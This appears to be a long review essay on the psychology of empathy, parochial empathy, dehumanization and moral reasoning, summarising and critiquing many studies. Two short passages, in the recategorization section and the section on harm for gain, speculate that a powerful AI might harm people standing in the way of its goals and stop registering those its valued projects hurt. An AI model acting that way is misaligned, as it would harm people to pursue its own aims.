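In *Parochial Empathy Predicts Reduced Altruism and the Endorsement of Passive Harm*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2017) argue that the way to assess empathy in a conflict is by how much more of it people feel for their in-group than for the out-group, rather than by the total amount. They measured this difference, called "parochial empathy", among Americans regarding Arabs, Hungarians regarding refugees and Greeks regarding Germans. Their argument matters for peace programmes, which often try to make participants more empathic on the reasonable assumption that empathic people treat others better.

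In the American sample, 84 people read about good and bad events in the lives of English speakers on their own team and Arabic speakers on a competing one. They could then solve up to 20 extra puzzles, each earning ten cents for the Arab Red Crescent. A week later, 68 of them said what share of US visas should go to Arabs and divided some money between victims of the Boston Marathon bombings and civilian victims of drone strikes in Afghanistan and Yemen.

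The average gap in empathy was small (80.7 for Americans and 78.3 for Arabs), but Bruneau and colleagues found that people with a larger gap were less generous on every measure. The weakest correlation was modest, at about 0.24. In all three countries, empathy for the out-group predicted more help and less harm, while empathy for the in-group predicted the reverse. Both patterns held after the researchers controlled for people's general concern for others. The harm was mostly passive, and *The Many Sides of Empathy* (Pacific Standard, 2018) gives the example of refusing aid that could prevent a terrorist attack.

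A simplified formula shows why this matters for anyone trying to raise empathy in general. Let $H$ be a person's willingness to help the out-group:

$$H = b_{\text{out}}E_{\text{out}} - b_{\text{in}}E_{\text{in}}$$

Here $E_{\text{out}}$ and $E_{\text{in}}$ are the person's empathy for each group, and $b_{\text{out}}$ and $b_{\text{in}}$ are positive weights. Suppose a training course raises both kinds of empathy by the same amount, $\Delta$. Willingness to help then changes by $(b_{\text{out}} - b_{\text{in}})\Delta$. If the weights are equal, willingness stays the same, and if the in-group weight is larger, it falls. It could also fall if the course mostly raises empathy for the in-group.

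This reading treats the weights as causes, but the study only measured correlations. Part of the in-group result could also come from how people use the rating scale, since some give high ratings on everything. Among people who give Arabs the same rating, those who rate Americans higher may simply feel less for Arabs by their own standards. In-group empathy would then help predict hostility without contributing to it.

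General empathy has some value too. *The negative impact of xenophobia on compassion with suffering out-group members* (2022) reports that xenophobia reduces compassion less in people with more trait empathy. *Empathy During Crises* also cites experiments that improved people's attitudes towards a stigmatized group by leading them to empathize with its members. Those experiments raised out-group empathy specifically, as Bruneau's team would recommend.

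### One girl and a waiting list

Empathy can be unfair even when nobody is hostile. In 1995 Daniel Batson and colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a seriously ill girl on a waiting list, and let them move her into a group that would get help immediately, which meant passing over other children. Participants led to feel empathy for Sheri were significantly more likely to move her.

In a companion experiment, participants acted as supervisors and assigned other people to tasks. Those who felt empathy for one worker tended to favour that worker, even though they agreed with the other participants that favouritism was less fair and less moral.

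The psychologist Paul Bloom has built a general case against empathy on results like these, most fully in his 2016 book *Against Empathy*. He objects to using affective empathy as a guide to what to do, and would rather people relied on a cooler compassion combined with reasoning about consequences. One of his examples is "Baby Jessica", a child who was trapped in a well as television crews filmed. Zaki's *Empathy Is a Moral Force* recounts that donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars while ignoring countless others who were suffering at the same time. Large numbers of victims barely affect empathy, because a viewer can imagine being one frightened child but not ten thousand. Empathy with victims on one's own side can also make people more willing to attack the other side.

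Jamil Zaki, a psychologist at Stanford, accepts much of this criticism and agrees that utilitarian principles guide policy better than feelings do. But he thinks critics wrongly treat empathy's limits as fixed. People often avoid empathizing because it would be expensive or painful, or would get in the way of competing, and their empathy changes when their motives do. For example, lonely people pay closer attention to what others feel, and people who think their peers value empathy show more of it, even towards out-groups.

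His other argument is that feelings move people to act on their principles. Abstract rules are hard to follow when people are hungry or mentally overloaded, while emotions work quickly and need little thought. He also cites a study in which volunteering lowered older people's risk of dying only if they volunteered out of concern for others. That finding shows a benefit to the volunteers, but it doesn't show that they helped others more.

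If people empathize with those they want to empathize with, something other than empathy has to make them want to empathize with a rival, which is awkward for Zaki. Bloom could say that this other thing, perhaps a belief in fairness, is what leads people to act morally. Zaki could reply that the belief alone wouldn't move most people to act. His example of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, the novel that increased support for abolishing slavery, fits both views. Readers' feelings for a few invented characters helped a cause that concerned millions, but abolitionists had already been arguing against slavery for decades.

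Some would defend partiality, since most people would think less of a parent who felt no more for their own child than for a stranger's. That defence doesn't cover the supervisors in Batson's study, who had no such tie to the worker they favoured. Empathy across group lines doesn't always serve justice either. Zaki cites research in which low-status people who empathized with higher-status people became more reluctant to criticize unequal access to education and resources.

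### Chimpanzees, ticks and oak trees

Human empathy for other species decreases with their evolutionary distance from us. In *Empathy and compassion toward other species decrease with evolutionary divergence time* (Miralles, Raymond and Lecointre, 2019), 2,347 Europeans viewed pairs of photographs drawn from 52 species, including humans, other animals, four plants and a fungus. About half chose the organism whose feelings they thought they could understand better. The rest chose which one to save if both were in danger of death.

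A species' score is the share of its pairings in which people picked it, so 0.5 is average. Scores ranged from 0.91 down to 0.12 on the understanding question and from 0.79 down to 0.08 on the saving question. Near the human end of the curve, the understanding score fell by about 0.12, and the saving score by about 0.08, for every extra 100 million years since the species and humans last shared an ancestor. The decline in understanding levelled off at around 611 million years (95% interval 518 to 703 million), roughly the boundary between jawed vertebrates and more distant species, starting with lampreys.

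Miralles and colleagues think participants were responding to visible resemblance, such as having a head and a front and back end, rather than calculating ancestry. Ratings of echinoderms, the group that includes starfish, support this. Echinoderms are closer relatives of humans than beetles are, but they have no obvious head, and people rated them about as hard to understand as plants.

The two questions gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.87, but people were much less willing to save the tick than its understanding score would predict, and much more willing to save the oak. Disgust at a parasite may explain the tick's low ranking. Danger in general can't fully explain it, because people were fairly keen to save the great white shark. The shark and the oak are both large, which may have made people more willing to save them.

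The "empathy" question measured how well people thought they could read an organism's feelings, which is closer to confidence in perspective-taking than to sharing a feeling. The forced choice only ranks organisms, so a low score doesn't show that people feel nothing for beetles. The study excluded domestic species, so the results don't cover the animals people farm for food, whose minds people sometimes deny.

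### How far can the boundary move?

Resemblance seems to matter a lot for empathy between species. Among humans, its effect is harder to separate from that of group membership, because membership changes who seems similar. In *Racial Bias in Neural Empathic Responses to Pain* (2013), participants assigned to arbitrary teams rated themselves as more similar to their own team (3.05) than to the other (2.50). So when people report feeling more for those who are like them, they may see the likeness because they share a group.

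With race, the causes are even harder to separate. *Insights From fMRI Studies Into Ingroup Bias* (2018) describes an experiment in which Chinese and Caucasian volunteers watched needles prick people's faces, and one pain-related brain area responded only when the face belonged to their own group. Another experiment found that White participants responded equally to Black and White people's suffering. Cikara and colleagues suggest that White Americans see Asians as more competitive than Black people, so rivalry would explain the different results. This is possible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and results from small brain-imaging studies often differ just because of noise.

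Membership in a newly invented team can strongly affect how people react to others' pain, even where race has a long and bitter history. In *(Not) part of the team* (2023), South African participants joined one of two teams that each had Black and White members. They took more pleasure in the other team's physical pain than in their own team's, and the effect was very large (η² = 0.64, where 1 would mean that team membership explained all the remaining variation).

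Familiarity is the weakest of the four explanations for hostility. Everyone in the Eagles and Rattlers experiments was a stranger, including the outsiders who got full sympathy, and Red Sox fans are hostile to Yankees fans despite being very familiar with them. But some kinds of knowledge can help. In *Minding the Gap*, Bruneau, Cikara and Saxe (2015) gave participants short descriptions of individual players on competing teams. The bias shrank, most of all when the descriptions covered what the players were thinking and feeling, apparently because readers stopped noticing which team each player was on. Ragusa (2025), in *Why Humans Prefer Phylogenetically Closer Species*, says that learning about the intelligence of octopuses or the cooperation of bees often increases compassion for them.

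Blurring the line between teams also narrows the empathy gap, even while they compete. Cikara and colleagues showed 72 people an on-screen diagram of the players' supposed social network, with the two teams either in separate clusters or mixed together. People felt worse about teammates' misfortunes than rivals', by 0.90 standard deviations when the clusters were separate and 0.43 when the teams were mixed. Pleasure at rivals' bad luck also fell by nearly half, but displeasure at their good luck didn't fall at all. These teams were only ten minutes old, so we shouldn't expect a diagram to have the same effect on groups that have fought for generations.

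Another approach, called recategorization, encourages people to see both sides as part of one larger group. Mark Levine and colleagues (2005) arranged for Manchester United supporters to see a jogger fall and hurt himself. Supporters who had just been thinking about their team helped him more often if he wore a United shirt than a Liverpool or plain one. Those who had instead been thinking about being football fans in general helped the Liverpool supporter nearly as readily, though they still tended to pass by the man in the plain shirt. The experiments involved only a few dozen people, but an AI that cared about its own kind would raise the same problem, since widening the group helps humans only if the AI counts them as part of it.

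## Why does dehumanization recur, and how much cruelty does it explain?

The volunteers who enjoyed seeing a rival soaked still knew that the rival disliked it. In many accounts of genocide, by contrast, killers stop seeing their victims as people at all. Dehumanization means treating or perceiving people as lacking human mental qualities or human standing. If it happens easily and removes the restraint that empathy provides, making someone more empathic won't protect the people they dehumanize.

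### What people deny to others

Psychologists use "dehumanization" to mean several different things. *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) describes two. In the first, people may see others as like animals, denying them qualities thought to separate humans from animals, such as refinement and rationality. In the second, people may see others as like machines, denying them qualities thought basic to human nature, such as warmth and emotional depth. *The Ascent of Man* (Kteily, Bruneau and colleagues, 2015) describes a study in which Italians saw Haitians as somewhat animal-like and Japanese people as somewhat machine-like. Each view was associated with less willingness to help that country's earthquake victims.

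Infrahumanization, a milder form of dehumanization, concerns emotions. Most people think animals feel fear and excitement, but consider embarrassment, compassion and bitterness uniquely human. The psychologist Jacques-Philippe Leyens and others have found that people credit their own group with more of these uniquely human emotions than other groups. This happens even between groups that aren't in violent conflict, such as French-speaking and Flemish-speaking Belgians.

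Kteily's team measured blatant dehumanization, the kind people express openly. They showed volunteers the "Ascent of Man" picture, in which five silhouettes progress from an ape-like ancestor to an upright modern human, and asked them to rate how evolved various groups were on a scale from 0 to 100. The 172 Americans in the first analysis rated Europeans and Japanese people about the same as Americans, but rated Mexican immigrants about 8 points lower, Arabs 10.6 points lower and Muslims 14 points lower. The instructions mentioned that some people seem "no different than lower animals", which may have encouraged low ratings, but another 96 Americans who saw no instructions rated Muslims and Americans almost the same as the first group did.

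The 172 participants also filled in a standard empathy questionnaire, and none of its four scales predicted how much they dehumanized other groups, though a sample of this size could miss a weak link. The belief that superior groups should dominate inferior ones did predict dehumanization, and a person can hold that belief while being very tender towards friends.

Measures of dehumanization often disagree. *No Evidence of Infrahumanization or Trait-Based Dehumanization*, a study of how children see gender-nonconforming peers, cites research in which people openly rated many groups, from newly invented teams to criminals, as less human but did not attribute fewer human emotions or traits to them. So a result about one kind of dehumanization may not hold for the others.

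### Ten students in a scanner

The best-known brain evidence comes from *Dehumanizing the Lowest of the Low* (Harris and Fiske, 2006). Ten Princeton students looked at 48 photographs of people from eight social groups and said whether each one made them feel pride, envy, pity or disgust. The medial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that usually becomes active when people think about people, responded significantly to groups including athletes, rich people and the elderly. It didn't respond significantly to homeless people or drug addicts, whom the students mostly found disgusting. It also didn't respond when 12 other students saw disgusting objects such as an overflowing toilet.

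The area did respond to homeless people and addicts, only more weakly, so the result doesn't show that the students saw them as things. Within the region that reacted to all the other groups, the strongest response to homeless people and addicts had a t-value of 2.79, compared with 3.55 to 4.27 for the others. With ten participants, this misses the 1% threshold that the researchers used but would pass the more common 5% one. When they compared each category with the average of the other three, the photographs of elderly and disabled people didn't produce extra activity either, although the theory didn't predict that students would dehumanize the elderly.

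Harriet Over (2019), in *Seven challenges for the dehumanisation hypothesis*, adds that people often criticize addicts for being greedy and lacking self-control, which are claims about their minds. At most, the scans suggest that the students gave less spontaneous thought to what homeless people were thinking or feeling. Such inattention may be enough to stop sympathy, even without a belief that homeless people aren't human.

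### Five ways for sympathy to fail

In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes traces failures of sympathy to five causes: not thinking about the sufferer, not registering them as a person, seeing them as an enemy, seeing them as unimportant, and wrongly believing that they are fine. People may fail to register someone as a person when they attend to the person's deformities rather than their face, or when they see them as an automaton without felt desires. Importance affects sympathy through the bodily arousal people feel on seeing someone, so a person who provokes no reaction gets little sympathy.

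Only the failure to register a person is dehumanization in the strict sense, but if a prison guard ignores a shivering prisoner, the prisoner is equally cold in all five cases. A rough formula shows how they fit together. Let $R$ be the reward or punishment that the guard feels:

$$R = k \cdot a \cdot p \cdot f \cdot m \cdot w$$

Here $k$ is how strongly the guard feels sympathy in general. $a$ is 1 if he is attending to the prisoner, $p$ is 1 if he registers the prisoner as a person, and each is otherwise 0. $f$ is 1 if he sees the prisoner as a friend and −1 if he sees an enemy. $m$ is how important the prisoner seems to him, and $w$ is how well the prisoner seems to be doing, which is negative if the prisoner seems to be suffering. Raising $k$, which is roughly what "more empathy" means, has no effect when $a$ or $p$ is 0, and when $f$ is −1 it makes the guard enjoy the prisoner's shivering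 more.

A high $k$ also makes the prisoner's suffering more unpleasant for the guard, so changing the other terms becomes more tempting. The simplest escape is to look away. Byrnes argues that people's thoughts drift towards whatever brings relief, as in wishful thinking, so they may also find reasons to see the sufferer as an enemy, a nobody, not really a person or not really suffering. This would explain why dehumanization recurs even in people with normal sympathy. The temptation should be strongest when helping requires a large sacrifice and leaving isn't possible, as is often the case for a guard.

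This explanation can't be complete, because people often keep looking at what upsets them. Besides the wish for admiration, Byrnes mentions love, a general drive to think about other people, and anxiety, which holds people's attention on upsetting things whether they like it or not.

### Harm first, excuses afterwards

If people dehumanize others to escape discomfort, they should do it most when they have caused the suffering themselves. Emanuele Castano and Roger Giner-Sorolla (2006) found that after people were reminded that their own group had killed members of another group, they saw the victims as less human.

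Byrnes's explanation only partly fits this. The victims could no longer be helped, and their suffering is just as sad whoever caused it. If it matters that one's *own* group did it, the motive is probably more self-respect than sympathy. In Byrnes's terms, that would be Approval Reward, the drive that otherwise helps people keep looking at a suffering friend. The same wish to be a good person can lead someone either to help a victim or to see them as less of a victim.

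People do something similar with animals. Brock Bastian and colleagues (2012) found that people think the animals they eat have simpler minds than pets do, and that they attribute less of a mind to a food animal when they are about to eat meat. The animal's mind is the same either way, so people seem to adjust their belief to suit what they want to eat. *Increased perception of the experience dimension of the animal mind*, a 2023 experiment, tested whether seeing more feeling in animals changes people's willingness to harm them for human benefit. Participants who came to see animals as having more feelings reported less willingness. This was evidence of an indirect effect through perceived feelings, but the overall difference between the groups was not clearly distinguishable from zero.

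People also dehumanize those who have hurt them, even when they have no cruelty of their own to excuse. Kteily and colleagues found that blatant dehumanization rose immediately after the Boston Marathon bombings and after two British Muslim men murdered Lee Rigby in Woolwich, London, while subtler measures didn't rise. Blatant dehumanization also strongly predicted support for torture and retaliation. *Darker Demons of our Nature* (Kteily and Bruneau, 2017) describes the result as a vicious cycle. Such a cycle could start when an attack makes the victims' side see the attackers' side as animals. That view supports a harsh response, which gives the other side the same reasons to dehumanize them.

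Power may also make dehumanization more likely. Gwinn, Judd and Park (2013) reported that people assigned to a position of power saw those with less power as less human. The review of power and social judgement found the same tendency. This may be because powerful people make more decisions that hurt others, such as layoffs and prison sentences, and so have more harm to justify. If so, caring about others would not remove the problem, because a caring person has more discomfort to relieve after each decision.

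People don't need power over a group to dehumanize it. Bruneau and Kteily (2017) surveyed 521 Israelis and 354 Palestinians during the 2014 Gaza war, in which Israel was far stronger. Each group dehumanized the other to an extreme and about equal degree. Fear and anger during the war may have hidden any effect that power has in calmer times.

### Rats, traitors and criminals

The philosopher David Livingstone Smith has collected many cases in which people who committed atrocities called their victims rats, lice or apes, and some seem to have meant it literally. He calls dehumanization "a psychological lubricant for the machinery of violence". Some killers have told interviewers after massacres that they didn't see their victims as human, although they had obvious reasons to say so.

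Over thinks this gets the psychology wrong. Nazi propagandists also called Jews criminals, traitors and swindlers, which only humans can be, often in the same text. Hermann Esser's *The Jewish World Plague* (1939), for example, uses weeds, parasites and worms alongside thieves and deceivers. Over also draws on the philosopher Kate Manne, who points out that perpetrators publicly humiliate their victims and kill some as a warning to the rest, which nobody does to rats. Perpetrators know that such cruelty works only on someone who can feel shame and understand a threat.

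On this view, being seen as human can put people in danger. Spite, cunning and disloyalty are human traits, and a group that seems to have them looks threatening and deserving of punishment. Over suspects that researchers missed this because they asked people how humans differ from animals, which brings reason and refinement to mind. If they had asked how humans differ from angels, the answers might have included greed and jealousy.

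Seeming less than human also doesn't always lead to harm. Parents adore their babies without thinking them rational or refined, and Hitler loved his dogs. Over suggests that animal insults are simply efficient. Calling people lice implies that they are dangerous, dirty, worthless and all alike, while calling them enemies implies only that they are dangerous.

Researchers who study dehumanization disputed Over's argument. Vaes, Paladino and Haslam (2021), in *Seven Clarifications on the Psychology of Dehumanization*, call her target "an unrecognizable straw man". Giner-Sorolla, Burgmer and Demir (2020), in *Commentary on Over (2020)*, write that nobody claims killers think their victims are identical to rats in every respect. They argue that people can see someone as cunning, and so as having a human mind, while also seeing them as lacking a conscience or a full capacity to suffer. They also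 object that Over's argument is close to unfalsifiable if she can treat even calling people rats as evidence that the speaker sees them as human.

They concede that researchers have mostly assumed, without testing it, that recognizing a human mind is enough to produce moral concern. They also concede that if denying someone certain emotions doesn't make people more reluctant to count that person as human, it would be simpler to call it denying emotions and drop the word "dehumanization".

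Over (2020), in *Falsifying the dehumanisation hypothesis*, replied with an alternative explanation of infrahumanization. Defenders of infrahumanization say that it can't be mere dislike, because people deny other groups unpleasant human emotions such as guilt as well as pleasant ones. Over argues that guilt makes people behave better, so saying that another group feels less of it is an insult. This is a good point about guilt, but it works less well for bitterness, which is not very admirable and which Kteily and colleagues still list among the emotions that people attribute more to their own side.

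Two later studies support Over, at least for insults and the subtler kinds of dehumanization. *Attribution of undesirable character traits, rather than trait-based dehumanization, predicts punishment decisions* (2024) reports that people's wish to punish someone depends on how bad that person's character seems, not on how human their traits seem. *Animalistic slurs increase harm by changing perceptions of social desirability* (2023) finds that animal slurs cause harm by making a group seem less desirable. However, the measure of blatant dehumanization predicts hostility even after researchers account for dislike, so prejudice may not fully explain that hostility.

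Much of this dispute is less relevant to whether care lasts than it seems. A victim's safety depends on whether the guard notices his suffering and wants it to stop, not on whether the guard privately classifies him as human. Both sides agree that people can fail to notice suffering, or fail to want it to stop, even when they know the victim is human.

### Counting words in Nazi propaganda

Landry, Orr and Mere (2022), in *Dehumanization and mass violence*, tried to test the two views on a real genocide. They extracted the passages about Jews, 57,011 words in all, from 140 pieces of translated Nazi propaganda dating from 1927 to 1945. They counted words for feeling, such as "hurt" and "enjoy", and words for thinking and acting on purpose, such as "plan". If denying that people think and feel helps make mass murder possible, these words should have become rarer before the Holocaust, whose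 start they date to July 1941.

In Nazi writing about Jews, words for feeling became rarer by about 0.004 percentage points a month (95% interval 0.001 to 0.008), or roughly two-thirds of a word in every hundred over the 164 months to July 1941. These words became more common in passages from the same documents that weren't about Jews, so the decline wasn't part of a general change in Nazi writing. Negative language about Jews showed no trend over the period, which counts against the idea that growing dislike explains the decline.

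The share of words for thinking and planning showed no clear trend before July 1941, but jumped by 0.47 percentage points afterwards. Landry and colleagues suggest that the propagandists had turned to demonization, portraying Jews as clever schemers with a subhuman morality. They speculate that this comforted executioners sickened by shooting civilians. If so, it would be another case of people doing harm first and finding an excuse for it later.

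The jump is poor evidence for this, because the same words also jumped by 0.45 points in the passages that weren't about Jews. The choice of words is better evidence, because "plans", "evil" and "sadistic" became more common in the passages about Jews, while "love" and "honor" became rarer.

The data are also thin. Only 58 of the 210 months had enough text to analyse, and about four-fifths of the months before July 1941 were missing. One person chose all the passages. Word counts also can't distinguish a writer who claims that Jews feel no pain from one who never mentions what they feel. And propagandists choose their words for an audience, so the counts are little direct evidence of what the killers thought. The results are compatible with both sides of the dispute, because the propaganda mentioned Jewish feelings less and less before the killing but often mentioned Jewish intentions during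 it.

### Harm for gain and harm as punishment

Perhaps both sides are right about different kinds of cruelty. A robber who shoots a shopkeeper wants money, and doesn't especially want the shopkeeper to suffer. A man who beats his sister's attacker wants him to suffer, and to know why. In *Dehumanization increases instrumental violence, but not moral violence*, Rai, Valdesolo and Graham (2017) argue that dehumanization makes people more willing to commit the first kind of violence but not the second. It is easier to harm someone for gain if they seem to feel little, but there is no point in punishing someone who can't feel or understand the punishment.

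In their research, people who thought that sweatshop workers had less capacity to plan, love or feel pain were more willing to endorse sweatshop labour. This is a correlation, and people who want cheap clothes may persuade themselves that the workers have less of these capacities. The researchers also tested for a causal effect in experiments that varied how human the victims seemed, and Holzmeister and colleagues (2024) ran a successful replication.

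In Behavioral Scientist's *Our Enemies Are Human. That’s Why We Want To Kill Them*, Rai and his co-authors make the stronger claim that moral violence emerges only when perpetrators see their victims as able to think and feel. The evidence for this claim is weaker. Chicago Policy Review's *How Our Perceptions of Victims’ Humanity Increases Some Violence, But Not All* calls the evidence inconclusive on whether making victims seem more human increases moral violence. If it does, some peace programmes could backfire. Over also worries that campaigns reminding people of an enemy's humanity could backfire, because people may then think of the enemy's malice.

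In practice, people who want revenge don't fit the division very neatly, because moral anger and dehumanization often go together. Bastian, Denson and Haslam (2013), in *The Roles of Dehumanization and Moral Outrage in Retributive Justice*, found that people who felt more anger, disgust or contempt towards criminals also dehumanized them more, with correlations between 0.21 and 0.37 in three studies. *‘It’s not just immoral!’* (2025) used a scale from "less evolved" to "more evolved" and found that the more harmful an act was, the less evolved people rated the person who did it.

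These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. An angry person can think that a murderer lacks self-restraint "like an animal" and still be sure that the murderer will feel the punishment. Rai's argument depends only on the second belief. At most, then, the claim that dehumanization doesn't increase moral violence holds for denying that victims have minds, not for everything that psychologists call dehumanization.

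Experimental evidence suggests that dehumanizing language can make people harsher. In a 1975 study by Albert Bandura and colleagues, which Kteily's team describe, participants gave stronger electric shocks to groups of "students" whom the experimenter had described in dehumanizing terms, though Over could reply that any nasty description would have had the same effect. People also underestimate others' minds every day in offices and hospitals, and almost none of this ends in violence. For violence to follow, someone must also want something that the harm provides and be in a position to get it.

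Harm for gain is the kind that matters most for a powerful AI. The usual fear is that such a system would hurt people because they are in the way of its goals, much as the robber does, and not because it thinks they deserve it. Dehumanization seems to make this kind of harm easier. An AI with something like Sympathy Reward would also have the guard's motive. It might well find it easier to stop registering the people hurt by a project it valued than to give up the project.

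## Does reasoning weaken empathy or widen it?

Reasoning here means working out what to believe or do from considerations one could state to someone else. A guard can reason badly and persuade himself that a shivering prisoner isn't really suffering, and an abolitionist can reason that a stranger across the ocean matters as much as a neighbour. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether reasoning mostly corrects the limits of sympathy or mostly supplies excuses for having none. More recently, psychologists have tried to settle this by making people think before they help.

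### Huck, Himmler and Edwards

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, compares three people who sincerely held moral principles he thinks were terrible. He uses "sympathy" for every sort of fellow-feeling, from pity to a reluctance to cause someone misfortune.

In Mark Twain's novel, Huck is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck has never heard anyone question slavery, so he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has done him no harm. When Jim says he will steal his own children if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified and paddles off to turn him in. Jim calls after him that Huck is his only friend. Then two men hunting runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, and Huck says he's white. Huck thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right. Bennett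 points out that all of Huck's arguments favour handing Jim over, and that he has only a feeling against it.

Bennett concludes that Heinrich Himmler, who ran the SS and its concentration camps, felt some human sympathy and overrode it out of what he took to be duty. Himmler told a group of SS generals that most of them knew what it meant to see a thousand corpses lying together, and that they had stuck it out and remained "decent fellows". Bennett treats Himmler's nausea and stomach convulsions as signs of the conflict. This reading may be too generous, because Himmler was flattering himself and his audience, and some of the evidence for his private anguish comes from Felix Kersten, who treated him. According to the Dutch historian Loe de Jong, Kersten's memoirs include an invented story about saving the Dutch people from deportation.

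Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, seems to have had no such conflict. He argued that because God is infinitely excellent, any crime against God is infinitely bad, and eternal torment is a proportionate punishment. He also thought that the saints in heaven would watch the damned suffer and rejoice, since it wouldn't be fitting to pity people whom God doesn't pity. Bennett calls this morality worse than Himmler's and suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life. Edwards was also a first-rate philosopher, and the steps of his argument follow well enough, so more skill at reasoning would not have led him to pity the damned.

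After lying to the slave hunters, Huck decides to give up on morality and do whatever "come handiest at the time". Bennett thinks this is a mistake, even for someone as kind as Huck, because principles help people when they are angry, depressed or mean. But he also thinks that people should stay sensitive to their sympathies and use them to question their principles. The poet Wilfred Owen, for example, went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier and became nearly a pacifist after seeing what the war did to people. People shouldn't always follow their sympathies, though. A mother may have to hand her sick, screaming child to the doctor, and Bennett thinks that a soldier fighting Hitler would have been right not to let individual horrors turn him into a pacifist.

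This advice gives no way to decide which side should win. Bennett admits that nobody can coherently call their own present principles bad. Himmler felt sick and explained it as the heavy burden of great deeds. From the inside, he had no way to tell whether his nausea was a weakness to overcome or a sign that he was doing something monstrous. Keeping one's principles open to revision is better than not doing so, but it doesn't provide a test for when to revise them.

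Other objections concern Huck. *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), an early reply, focuses on Bennett's idea that when sympathy beats morality, irrationality also beats reason. James Montmarquet argues that Huck deserves no praise for helping Jim, because he doesn't believe that he ought to. *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy* (2012) rejects this, arguing that people's everyday moral responses often don't work that way. Nomy Arpaly goes further and argues that Huck has spent weeks noticing that Jim is a person like himself, and that his reluctance responds to that fact even though he can't put it into words. If she is right, Huck acts on what he has learned about Jim rather than on what other people taught him about slaves, so his case doesn't show feeling defeating reason.

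### Five dollars for Rokia

Bennett's cases show that either side can win, but three cases are too few to show which result is typical. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people at a university in Pennsylvania five dollars to fill in a survey, then invited them to give some of the money to Save the Children. Some participants saw a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others read statistics about millions of hungry people in several African countries. On average, those who saw Rokia gave $2.83 and those who read the statistics gave $1.17. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

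Half of the 121 participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to particular victims than to statistics. They gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 for the statistical victims. The lesson made their giving more consistent only by reducing what they gave for Rokia.

Two more experiments used different ways of making people think and had similar results. When the statistics appeared beside Rokia's photograph, the average gift fell from $2.38 to $1.43. People who had just done some arithmetic gave her $1.19, while people who had just described their feelings about words such as "baby" gave $2.34.

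As Small and colleagues point out, nobody can say how much it is correct to give, so the only clear mistake is inconsistency. This is a serious problem for the hope that reasoning will widen concern, because a person can become consistent either by caring more about strangers or by caring less about everyone else.

However, the experiments were small, with about 30 people reading each version of the first one, and the effect they built on now looks doubtful. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated two of the experiments with hypothetical donations and found no identifiable victim effect. Their 95% interval ruled out an effect that explained more than 0.3% of the variation in giving. Their participants weren't especially generous to Rokia, so there was no extra generosity for the lesson to remove.

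Hypothetical money may not tempt people as much as five real dollar bills, so the original finding could still hold for real gifts. But the wider evidence looks weak too. Feldman notes in a signed peer review that a meta-analysis of 41 effects found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier's team reanalysed the same studies and found signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. In their reanalysis, the correlation fell to 0.002.

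The evidence conflicts on whether people give more to one named child than to several. Hart, Lane and Chinn (2018), in *The elusive power of the individual victim*, found no difference between charity appeals featuring one victim and many. Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad?*, found a difference when they told 245 Israeli students about either one child or eight children with cancer. Each student said how much of a possible 100-shekel prize they would donate. Some answered immediately, some first read an instruction to rely only on rational considerations, and others first rated how much various considerations, including the number of children, should matter.

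Without this prompting, students pledged an average of 65 shekels for the single child and 39 for the eight. With it, they pledged 47 and 52. Similarly, in a study of 655 people in Sweden, more people were willing to give anything at all for one child (78% against 65%), but this difference disappeared when people deliberated.

Moche and colleagues conclude that thinking made people less willing to help overall, but the Israeli amounts don't really support this. The rise in giving to the eight children could be chance, but so could the fall in the average across both appeals, from about 52 shekels to 49. Among students who read about the eight children, those told to be rational were more likely to give something (95%) than those who answered immediately (73%). These results suggest that thinking brought the amounts given to the two appeals closer together, but it isn't clear that it lowered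 generosity in general.

Thinking can also help people who attract little sympathy. Small and colleagues describe a 2002 study by Linda Skitka and others, in which participants decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidized treatment. Liberals who were given a second mental task were less willing to help patients who seemed responsible for catching the disease. Liberals who could think freely helped these patients as much as other patients. Conservatives helped them less in both conditions. Being able to think freely seems to have had different effects on people who started with different views about blame.

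### One child or eight

People may also avoid feeling compassion because they can see what it would commit them to. In *Escaping Affect*, Cameron and Payne (2011) proposed this as an explanation for "the collapse of compassion", in which people feel no more for many victims than for one, or even feel less. The usual explanation was that emotions respond to individuals and not to groups, but Cameron and Payne noticed that 15 of the 22 studies they reviewed showing the collapse had asked participants for money.

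In the first experiment, 120 students saw either one or eight named children from Darfur, a war-torn region of Sudan. Some expected only to rate their feelings, while others also expected to be asked how much they would donate. Students who didn't expect the donation question felt more compassion for eight children than for one. Among those who did expect it, that difference disappeared, and compassion leaned slightly towards the single child.

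A second experiment used a sliding scale to record how upset 60 students felt over a minute. This time everyone expected to be asked for money. Only students who were good at managing their emotions felt clearly less for several children than for one. Their distress about the group didn't rise and then fall, so Cameron and Payne concluded that these students had stopped the feeling from developing at all. If so, the people best able to stay calm enough to help would also be the best able to keep themselves from feeling that they should.

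The first experiment didn't replicate when Hagman, Tinghög and colleagues repeated it online with 1,177 Americans (*Motivated Down-Regulation of Emotion and Compassion Collapse Revisited*, 2022). Compassion was a little higher for eight children than for one, and expecting a request for money made no difference. Participants' scores on a short version of the questionnaire about managing emotions didn't affect the comparison between one child and eight either.

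The study's design may be part of the problem. More than half of the people who had heard nothing about a donation said they expected to be asked for one anyway, presumably because photographs of suffering children usually come from charities. But Hagman and colleagues found that people who said they had expected a request felt slightly more compassion than those who hadn't, the opposite of what Cameron and Payne's explanation predicts.

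Paul Slovic, a leading supporter of the rival explanation, was on the replication team, but the result gives that explanation little support. If emotions don't respond to groups, compassion shouldn't have been higher for eight children. Zaki's argument that people often choose not to empathize also loses some support, since he cited the 2011 experiment. People can dampen their feelings on request, as participants did in Cameron and Payne's third experiment, but it is still unclear whether they often do so unprompted to save money.

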